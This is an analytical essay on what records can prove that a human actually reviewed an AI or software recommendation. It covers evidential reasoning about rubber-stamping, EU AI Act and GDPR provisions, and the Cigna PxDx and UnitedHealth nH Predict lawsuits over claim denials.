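# Proving that a human reviewed an AI's output: access, engagement and the evidence for each

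## What a record of human review can and cannot show

Human review of AI output places a person between what an AI system produces (a score, a recommendation, a draft) and what an organisation does with it. Insurers, employers, hospitals and public authorities use it, partly to catch errors and partly because some laws treat a decision differently when a person took part in it. These organisations also keep records of the review, including lists of staff with access to the system, logs of the files they opened, signatures and comments. After a harm or a complaint, these records may be the only evidence of what the reviewer did, because someone who handles hundreds of similar cases a week is unlikely to remember one of them.

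Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office has a queue of applications, each with a recommendation from an AI system. In one case the system recommends refusal. She clicks "approve" to accept the recommendation, the office refuses the application, and its log records her user name, the case number and the time, 14:03:22. Months later the applicant appeals, and the office produces that log entry as proof that a person reviewed the case. The entry shows that someone logged in under her name sent an approval at that moment. It would be the same whether she had first spent ten minutes on the bank statements or had clicked through forty cases while on the phone.

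### From access to decision

Four steps lead from the AI's output to a decision that a person really made. Access means the person was able to see the output because it was on a dashboard, in a file or in a queue open to her. Opening means a screen displayed it to her. Engagement means she read it and weighed it against the facts of the case or other information. Decision means she chose the outcome and had the authority to choose a different one.

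A reviewer can decide a case without engaging with it. The caseworker on the phone has access to the files, has opened them, and decides each outcome with full authority to decide differently, but she doesn't engage with the material. Approval without engagement is rubber-stamping, and because it happens, proof that someone made a decision doesn't establish that they read anything.

The records that organisations commonly keep reach different distances along this path.

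| Record | Highest step it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Access | Whether the person ever looked |
| View log | Opening | Whether the person read what the screen displayed |
| Time stamp | Opening | What the person did between two stamps |
| Sign-off (a signature, click or tick) | Decision, if the person had authority to refuse | Whether any engagement came before it |
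| Written reason | Engagement, if it contains case facts absent from the AI's output | Who wrote it, and whether before or after the decision |
| Changed outcome | Decision | Why the person changed it, and how she treated the cases she left alone |

Permission lists are weak evidence that a human reviewed an AI's output, but companies still rely on them. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that answer a legal requirement for human oversight by pointing to an organisational chart, which shows only who could have reviewed the output.

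Time stamps are better evidence against an organisation's claim of human review than for it. A reviewer who approved a recommendation four seconds after opening a thirty-page file did not read the file in that sitting. If she approved it after ten minutes, she may have read the file or spent the time on something else.

A written reason can be better evidence of engagement than anything else in the table, but only when it contains something the reviewer could not have copied from the AI's output, such as a date in a bank statement or a contradiction between two letters. "Recommendation reviewed and agreed" shows no more than a sign-off does. A changed outcome is good evidence that the reviewer had real authority, because she used it. It usually points to engagement as well, though a reviewer can also change an outcome to fill a quota. But it is evidence only about the cases she changed, and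 there will be few of those when the AI is mostly right.

### How little an approval proves

Approvals are weak evidence of careful review. Suppose an AI system errs in 5% of cases and a careful reviewer catches 80% of its errors. She overrides 4% of the outputs (80% of 5%) and approves the other 96%, while a reviewer who approves every output without checking it approves 100%.

Now an investigator finds one approval. A reviewer who rubber-stamps was certain to give it, and a careful reviewer had a 0.96 probability of giving it. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1/0.96, or about 1.04. An investigator who began with even odds between the two kinds of reviewer would raise the probability of rubber-stamping from 50% to 51%. The approval is therefore very weak evidence of neglect and no evidence of care.

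The rubber-stamper always produces a run of a hundred approvals, while the careful reviewer does so with probability 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. Such a run is therefore about 59 times as likely from the rubber-stamper. Even an investigator who initially believed that only one reviewer in ten rubber-stamps would put the probability that this one does at about 87%.

That finding describes a habit, but the applicant wants to know about one case, and all hundred lines in the log look alike. A reviewer who reads a random half of her files carefully and approves the rest without checking them approves 98% of outputs overall, so she would produce the same unbroken run about 13% of the time. Nobody could tell from the run whether she had read the applicant's file carefully.

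The figure of 59 to 1 also rests on assumptions that real offices may not meet. It assumes that cases are independent. If the AI's errors come in clusters, for example because it handles one new type of document badly, a careful reviewer can go a long time with nothing to catch, and a long run of approvals is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping. The figure also assumes that the error rate is known. If the AI errs in 1% of cases instead of 5%, the careful reviewer approves 99.2% of outputs, and a hundred approvals in a row favour rubber-stamping by only 2.2 to 1. It would take about 500 to restore the original figure. An approval record is therefore weaker evidence about the reviewers when the AI is more accurate. Finally, the example assumes that the careful reviewer never overrides a correct output. If she overrode 2% of correct outputs, with the AI's error rate at 5%, she would approve fewer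 outputs overall, and a hundred approvals in a row would favour rubber-stamping by roughly 440 to 1.

An approval is much stronger evidence when the investigator knows that the output was wrong, as is often the case when a dispute begins. The careful reviewer approves 20% of wrong outputs and the rubber-stamper approves all of them. One approved error therefore favours rubber-stamping by 5 to 1, about as much as forty approvals of unknown quality. Tests with planted errors, which are known mistakes mixed in with real items, rely on this difference. But the ratio holds only if the investigator did not go looking for the error. In a thousand outputs, the careful reviewer approves about ten wrong ones and the rubber-stamper about fifty, so anyone free to search the whole file will find approved errors in either case.

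The careful reviewer and the rubber-stamper, treated as two people in the example, can be the same person in different months. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The conditions in the example could plausibly encourage it, because with an error rate of 5%, nineteen careful checks in twenty find nothing. The bias can also affect a reviewer who opens the file and reads it, but looks for whatever supports the recommendation. A record of her engagement would be accurate even though her check was poor. If the share of errors she catches falls from 80% to 40%, her recorded approval rate rises from 96% to 98%, halfway to the rubber-stamper's 100%.

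### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a way to state what a sign-off establishes. They separate two things that the phrase "human in the loop" conflates: the person's place in the causal chain and how she forms her judgment. A required approval is a gate, because the process yields no decision without it. A veto window is a switch, because the process runs by default and a person may stop or redirect it. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two, whereas an older scale of automation levels presents the difference as a small step in degree, with the computer acting on approval at level five and allowing a limited time for a veto at level six.

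The distinction matters for evidence because only gates leave a trace every time. The caseworker's click is a gate, and Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as one "however routine". The office's log therefore proves that, under the office's procedure, there would have been no refusal without the click. It does not prove how she judged the case. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they reach a view independently or through the machine's representation of the case.

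The record is weaker evidence of review when the supervisor has a switch to stop outputs and otherwise lets them pass. A supervisor who watches every output closely and rightly stops none leaves the same record of interventions as one who is absent. Baum and Laux do not regard watching without intervening as idle, because an attentive supervisor would have stopped a defective output. But a log records only what happened, so it cannot show that she would have done so.

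### What European law requires

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields where these systems are used. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices can also qualify as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to proving that a human reviewed an output.

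According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, follow the product once it is on the market and monitor its operation. The article mentions reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. For these systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even these requirements, the most demanding in the article, do not include a record of what those people compared.

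Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the article does not explain how anyone would show that an overseer had stayed aware. A system could give an overseer all of these abilities without the overseer ever using one. Biometric identification is again the exception, because the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.

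According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in use. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant appeals in the eighth month, the office may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

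An organisation can therefore meet a duty to log without meeting a duty to oversee, or the reverse. A system might record every event with nobody overseeing it, or a trained supervisor might have full authority over a system that records nothing. Even if the benefits office met both duties, with a complete log of recommendations and a well-trained caseworker who had a working override button, its files might not show whether she read this application. Outside the biometric exception, none of the three articles expressly requires a record that a person examined a particular output.

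The EU AI Act's logging rules do not bind anyone yet. They were to apply to high-risk uses such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses, which Annex III of the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The amendment did not change the logging duty itself, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act applies to systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system like the caseworker's could fall under the 2030 deadline if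 it is running before December 2027 and nobody redesigns it.

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, already applies and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions made under any of the exceptions may not be based on health data or other special categories of data unless further conditions are met.

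Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends largely on the word "solely", which the article does not define. It does not set a minimum for what a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated, or specify who has to prove that a person took part. The question of who bears that burden has reached the European courts. UK law uses the test of "meaningful human involvement". A person who uses the article's safeguard and asks for human intervention gets another review, but may find it just as hard to learn whether anyone engaged with the case the second time.

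Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as a demand for a human gate, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns someone able to correct a process from outside it. They hold that the right causal position is typically necessary to meet a legal demand but not sufficient, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position effectively. They therefore do not endorse a purely causal reading of "solely", under which the caseworker's click would be enough to take the refusal out of Article 22 even if she never looked up from the phone.

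The wording of Article 22 could still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider reform. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the amendment. The Council has since agreed its negotiating position on the reform, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, but the 2016 text still stands.

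### Why an unaltered log can fail to answer

Organisations often defend their logs by showing that nobody tampered with them. Cryptographic methods are useful here because they can make later changes detectable, but an intact log can still lack the fact in dispute. Janssen's technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026) argues that showing a log is unaltered answers a different question from the one a court or regulator asks.

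Under Janssen's definition, a record can be used to answer a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, reliably recovers the true answer across the cases in scope. A record fails this test when two situations could produce the same record but have different true answers. For example, the caseworker's line at 14:03:22 is identical whether or not she read the file, so no analysis of the line can determine whether she did.

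Janssen uses this to derive a criterion for yes-or-no questions about specific events. The record must contain the legal category of the event and the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time or which information came from which source. In one of the report's illustrations, two AI agents work at a financial firm. One may read confidential files about a pending deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. The log shows a read and a send, both permitted. Whether the firm broke the law depends on whether the message drew on the files, which a plain log of actions does not record. Another illustration concerns whether a human was able to intervene. A plain log shows that an action ran, but the record would also have to show that a particular person had the power to override it at that moment and enough time to do so.

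Janssen's example concerns whether someone could intervene, which corresponds roughly to access plus authority. Whether someone did review is a further question, but parts of the criterion apply to it well. A useful record would mark the click as a review of the merits rather than an acknowledgement that closes a window. It would also tie the click to the exact version of the output on the screen and show that it came before the decision took effect, from someone who had authority at that time. Our caseworker's log has none of this, and even a log with all of it would not record whether she weighed anything, because no database field captures that directly. Janssen concedes a similar limit for information that a person carries from one screen to another without any system recording it.

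The criterion states what a record needs but does not guarantee that a record with those features is honest or complete. Janssen writes that it "buys legibility, not truthfulness", since an organisation can falsely label every click "substantive review". The report rates as contestable its own claim that a plain log may satisfy Article 12 while failing to support the oversight that Article 14 requires.

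A fair objection to Janssen's definition is that courts rarely require one record to yield the answer reliably by itself. They combine records with testimony and draw inferences, and in civil cases they usually need only find something more likely than not. A run of a hundred approvals does not "answer", in Janssen's sense, whether a reviewer rubber-stamps, but odds of 59 to 1 are evidence that a court could reasonably act on. The criterion is more useful for spotting when a log cannot prove the case alone than for deciding how much weight to give the log alongside other evidence.

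The criterion is also one author's proposal, and nobody has tested it. Janssen has published a plan for an experiment in which three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases. The first panel would see only a log of actions, the second would see the log with the links between events added, and the third would also see the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on the links, the criterion would be false or trivial by Janssen's own account. Janssen had not yet recruited the panels when the plan was published.

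## Cigna: insurance claims denied at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. Citing internal documents, the article reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors had signed these denials, so the dispute is about what they did before signing.

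### How PxDx worked

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason to pay for it. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis, and software checks the pair against the list. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, one of Cigna's own doctors, who can sign the denial in a batch with many others. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that fifty denials took ten seconds.

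Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who developed PxDx after Cigna recruited him in 2010, told the reporters that the system was meant to make it cheaper to deny claims for inexpensive tests. An ordinary denial required a nurse to screen the claim and a medical director to review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had made more sense to pay for those tests. Muney said his group had already built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, whose parent company now faces its own litigation over denied care.

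One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a blood test in the autumn of 2021. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

A Cigna press release (2023) says that the PxDx software is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but nothing in the public descriptions suggests that PxDx learns from data. Either way, software proposed a denial and a person approved it, so the problem of proving human review is the same.

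### What an average of 1.2 seconds proves

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. That is two and a half working weeks for one person, and all the doctors who signed the denials shared that time.

The average limits how many claims the doctors could have reviewed properly. If a proper review takes at least one minute, then in 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, they could have properly reviewed at most 6,000 of the 300,000 claims (2%), and only if they spent no time on the rest. If ten seconds is enough, the maximum rises to 36,000 claims (12%).

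An average review time is better evidence than a run of approvals. A caseworker who reads half her files carefully can still approve a hundred in a row, but a doctor who gives half her claims a minute each averages at least 30 seconds. An average of 1.2 seconds therefore rules out careful review as a general practice, provided that the figure is accurate and includes the reading. A particular patient's claim could still be one of the 6,000 that could have had a minute of a doctor's time. For a patient chosen at random, the chance of that was at most 2%, and a court that asks only what is more likely than not might accept this as proof that her claim was not carefully reviewed.

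The number of denials also limits how long the average review could have taken. This limit is looser but does not depend on the 1.2-second figure. ProPublica gives two-month totals for three medical directors from an internal spreadsheet. January and February 2022 had 41 weekdays, or 328 hours at eight hours a day. The table shows how long each director's denials would take at the reported average, and how much time per claim each director would have had if they had spent all 328 hours on PxDx.

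| Denials in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time available per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.8 seconds |
| Over 80,000 | 27 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| Over 63,000 | 21 hours | 18.7 seconds |

The last column overstates the time available per claim, since it assumes no holidays, breaks or other work. Even so, the director with the most denials, who signed van Terheyden's letter, had less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna could rebut this only by disputing the counts or showing that she worked much longer days. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the spreadsheet's numbers were total denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about them. The three directors account for 264,000 denials, most of the reported total, so the average mostly reflects their work. Colleagues with fewer claims may have spent longer on each.

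Average time per claim can also mislead, because it assumes that each claim is read separately. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of fifty takes a minute. If all fifty are bills for the same vitamin D test, a director could spend that minute scanning a column of diagnosis codes for one that the software had matched wrongly. She would have checked the codes, but she could not have learned why any of the doctors ordered the test. Time per case is most informative when files differ and a reviewer has to open each one.

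### Where the figure came from

ProPublica does not explain the calculation behind the 1.2-second average. The article describes monthly scorecards, spreadsheets that show medical directors how fast they have cleared PxDx cases. An average time per case requires a total time as well as a count of cases, and its meaning depends on how that time was measured. If Cigna's software measured the time from opening a batch to submitting it, the figure includes any reading on that screen as well as the signing. If it timed only the final step, the figure measures signing, and a doctor might have read the claims beforehand. If the directors reported their own hours, the figure's accuracy depends on their timekeeping.

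The former doctor's "10 seconds to do 50" works out at 0.2 seconds per claim, six times as fast as the 1.2-second average. The difference might be time spent loading a batch or glancing through it, or the doctor may have been speaking loosely. The quotation supports the claim that doctors signed very quickly, but it does not confirm the 1.2-second figure.

Better data may exist, because Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Cigna tracks every minute its staff doctors spend deciding whether to pay for care. Their main source, the former medical director Debby Day, worked on files that nurses had already reviewed and described catching errors such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which avoided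 an almost certain denial. A correction like that is good evidence of engagement. Day also said her bosses told her to work faster.

The 1.2-second figure has since appeared in a lawsuit and a federal court order, but neither independently confirms it, because the plaintiffs took it from the article and the judge took it from the plaintiffs.

Sometimes the only evidence of the time spent on each case is testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that he said the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and according to the article the main check was that the target was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence,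 and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. The officer's testimony also describes what he did in those 20 seconds, which a timer could not record. But the figure is an estimate from memory, and the article includes no log to check it against. The army's statement is equally weak evidence of what analysts did, because it only describes what they are required to do.

### Cigna's defence

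Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna gives a fuller defence on a web page, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, which describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payments to doctors. The tool covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and pays 94% of the claims it handles automatically. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

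Cigna also says that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. Doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a claim that PxDx denies, and any doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. The company says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It compares PxDx to the process used by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, which also denies claims with the wrong codes. Cigna says its own process offers more because medical directors review every mismatch and are available to discuss it.

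Most of these points concern how much harm PxDx did. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that PxDx did not pay automatically, the system handled about five million claims in those two months and paid about 4.7 million of them without delay. That is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of how the other 300,000 were reviewed. The comparison with Medicare is also incomplete. According to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for wrong coding rather than on medical grounds, whereas Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary.

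Cigna's most specific account of the review is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their positions. Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another. They state that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The patient's medical record is not on that list, and former employees told the reporters that directors never saw one, so both accounts are compatible with nobody opening a patient's file. It remains disputed whether directors looked at the codes and the policy, and whether doing so would amount to a medical review.

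The lawyers add that directors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on peer-reviewed research. This suggests a stronger argument, that doctors had already used their medical judgement when they wrote the list. If a policy covers vitamin D tests only for certain diagnoses, every claim without one of those diagnoses gets the same answer, whoever reviews it. Specialists who study the literature once, without hurry, may also judge better than a tired doctor answering the same question thousands of times. On this view, it isn't scandalous for a director to sign a denial in 1.2 seconds, because the policy has already settled the decision.

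The argument works only if the codes contain everything that matters about the patient, and in van Terheyden's case they did not. The test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An independent doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

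Cigna's lawyers concede that the codes can be incomplete, writing that medical directors "can and would overturn" denials on appeal when they receive information that establishes medical necessity. For those patients, the list had not settled whether the treatment was medically necessary. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many such patients there were, and the number of successful appeals is a poor estimate because the company expected only 5% of people to appeal.

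If the judgement was made when the list was written, the evidence for it would be a record of who wrote each entry, what research they used and who approved it. The signatures on individual denials would add almost nothing. Muney came close to saying this when he told the reporters that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". When Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, an internal presentation estimated that this would produce over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. The presentation shows that cost was part of the discussion, though it does not prove that the entry was medically wrong. It would also be awkward for Cigna to argue that the list made the decision, because its insurance plans, according to the patients who sued it, promised a decision by a medical director.

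### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) names six plaintiffs and alleges that medical directors were not involved in reviewing patients' claims. It relies mainly on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, which requires whoever administers a plan to follow its terms. It also cites a California law that allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

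Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to deny claims, so the plans' promise had been kept. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plans' wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He thought reading them that way would be an abuse of discretion even under the standard most favourable to Cigna. In Baum and Laux's terms, the doctor's click was a gate, since Cigna issued no PxDx denial without it, but a gate alone could not satisfy a promise that a doctor would determine medical necessity.

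The judge reached the same result under the California law, adding that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The judge therefore decided that only pushing a button would break the plans' promise, without deciding whether Cigna's doctors did that.

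The judge did weigh evidence on whether PxDx had handled the claims of three of the plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, and ruled for Cigna. Cigna submitted a declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, stating that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, with the codes and the coverage policy. The three plaintiffs had no such letter on file. The plaintiffs replied that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but produced no evidence for this. The judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not handled the three plaintiffs' claims, and dismissed their objections to its use.

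A missing letter was good evidence because, by Kessel's account, PxDx always produced one. The inference is only as reliable as that account, which the plaintiffs had no documents to test. Still, the example shows that it is much easier to prove whether a system processed a claim than whether a doctor thought about it. Cigna has not publicly identified any record that is always created when a medical director reads a claim.

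The judge ruled that Randall Rentsch, a fourth plaintiff, had waited too long to bring his claim under California law because, according to the complaint, a 2016 denial letter had mentioned PxDx. Five weeks later, Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that it had sent him that letter.

The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Rentsch and two others could still pursue the claim that Cigna broke its duties by using PxDx, and those two others could also pursue the California claim. By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*,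 a similar case in Connecticut. If Cigna's minute-by-minute tracking covers PxDx, the data behind the 1.2-second figure could be among those pages.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. An average time per claim is more useful in a class action than in an individual case, because it describes how Cigna treated the whole batch. Cigna opposes a class, arguing that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim. The medical reasons may differ, but that argument is in tension with a process in which doctors signed denials in batches. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

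## UnitedHealth: which records could show that physicians decided

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action in Minnesota, raises the same question as the Cigna lawsuit, but no figure for time per case has been published. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the federal government. They needed care after leaving hospital, and they or their families say that UnitedHealth stopped paying for it too soon or never started. They allege that a computer forecast in effect made those decisions. UnitedHealth says that physicians made them, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

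### The forecast and the physician

The forecast comes from nH Predict, a tool used by naviHealth. In July 2019 naviHealth began managing post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for UnitedHealth's Medicare plans, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. nH Predict uses data about earlier patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. It estimates a new patient's length of stay, likely recovery, need for support at home and risk of returning to hospital.

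According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows each patient and uses the forecast to help choose dates for reviewing whether coverage should continue. At each review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says they judge each patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators and about 122 medical directors.

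Each denial should therefore have a named physician behind it, and UnitedHealth has given the plaintiffs the names for their own cases. In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician is a gate, but the plaintiffs complain that the gate made no difference. Their lawyers allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) that UnitedHealth calls the tool's outputs recommendations but does not let employees deviate from them, and disciplines or dismisses those who do. The original complaint cited an article in the health-news outlet Stat for the claim about discipline, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

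The plaintiffs also point to similarities among their cases, listing ten stays for which UnitedHealth allegedly ended coverage after roughly 8 to 19 days. But coordinators use the forecast to schedule reviews, so a director would first see a case near the predicted date, and coverage would tend to end around then even if every director judged independently. The rate at which directors extended coverage in the cases that reached them would be more informative.

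UnitedHealth supports its account with sworn statements from naviHealth managers about how reviews are supposed to work. Until May 2023, staff who could not approve a patient's admission to a nursing facility ran an nH Predict report when they referred the request to a director. UnitedHealth's lawyers write that directors "have never relied on" the tool to deny such requests, but the paragraph they cite from a sworn statement explains only when staff ran the reports, not what directors did with them.

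### Why the promise of a physician matters

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract. Both rest on the company's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge wrote that whether it kept to that statement was a matter of "basic contract principles".

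UnitedHealth Group (2025) asked Tunheim to reconsider, arguing that this wording follows a Medicare regulation and that the Medicare Act therefore overrides the contract claims too. He refused, but he limited the claims to breaches of the plan documents' terms.

The ruling makes human review central to the case. The plaintiffs have to prove only that UnitedHealth did not decide in the way it had promised, not that a patient needed another week of care. UnitedHealth would have kept its promise if a physician read the file and wrongly ended coverage, but arguably not if a physician signed a correct denial without reading anything.

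The two sides describe the alleged breach differently. For UnitedHealth, the question is whether it used nH Predict "in place of" physicians, and a physician's signature is some evidence that it did not. The plaintiffs allege a failure to make "any legitimate individual medical necessity determination", which could be true even if a physician signed the denial. The California judge in the Cigna case took the stricter view of a similar promise, but his ruling does not bind the court in Minnesota.

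### What the judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce

A direct record of the physicians' reasoning may exist. UnitedHealth filed a "Medical Director Review Form" for one patient, Frank Perry, to show that it had approved a request he says it denied. If directors complete such a form for every denial, their written reasons might include facts about the patient that were not in the forecast, which would be good evidence of engagement. The form's contents were not public because it was filed under a temporary seal.

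Most of the other evidence is indirect. In the same court's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. The test at this stage is whether material is relevant and worth the burden of producing it, so her rulings are not findings that UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents on nursing-facility claims and staff training since January 2017 | Documents on rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
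| Design | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute claims, and papers on buying naviHealth to handle them | General company value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
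| Oversight | Papers of the internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and its members' names | None |
| Investigations | Government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Reviewers | Names of those involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | Names for the rest of the class |

Policies and training materials could show what UnitedHealth told its reviewers to do. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, partly on Medicare's criteria. The plaintiffs' account would be more plausible if the materials also taught directors to treat the predicted discharge date as the end of coverage, and UnitedHealth's would be more plausible if they told directors to set the forecast aside. Neither instruction would prove what a director did in a particular case. UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from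 before July 2019, when it did not yet use nH Predict. Elkins replied that a change in UnitedHealth's practices when it adopted the tool could be circumstantial evidence of a breach.

The judge allowed the plaintiffs to look for evidence that naviHealth designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions. Such evidence would be damaging, but it would show what the designers intended rather than how people used the tool. Physicians can ignore a tool meant to replace them, and managers can turn a discharge-planning tool into a limit on coverage by measuring staff against it.

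The source code could show how nH Predict produced a forecast, but not whether a physician adopted it. The tool's accuracy matters more, because if its forecasts are usually right, frequent agreement with them is weak evidence that physicians rubber-stamped them. The plaintiffs may still learn how accurate the tool was, because UnitedHealth must produce all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict.

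**Projected savings.** If UnitedHealth expected naviHealth to shorten the average nursing-facility stay by, say, three days, it was counting on that result before any physician had seen the patients. But some of the savings could come from better planning, since patients can leave sooner if their families arrange home care early. The projection would be much stronger evidence for the plaintiffs if UnitedHealth had assumed more denials, as Cigna did in its estimate for the nerve test.

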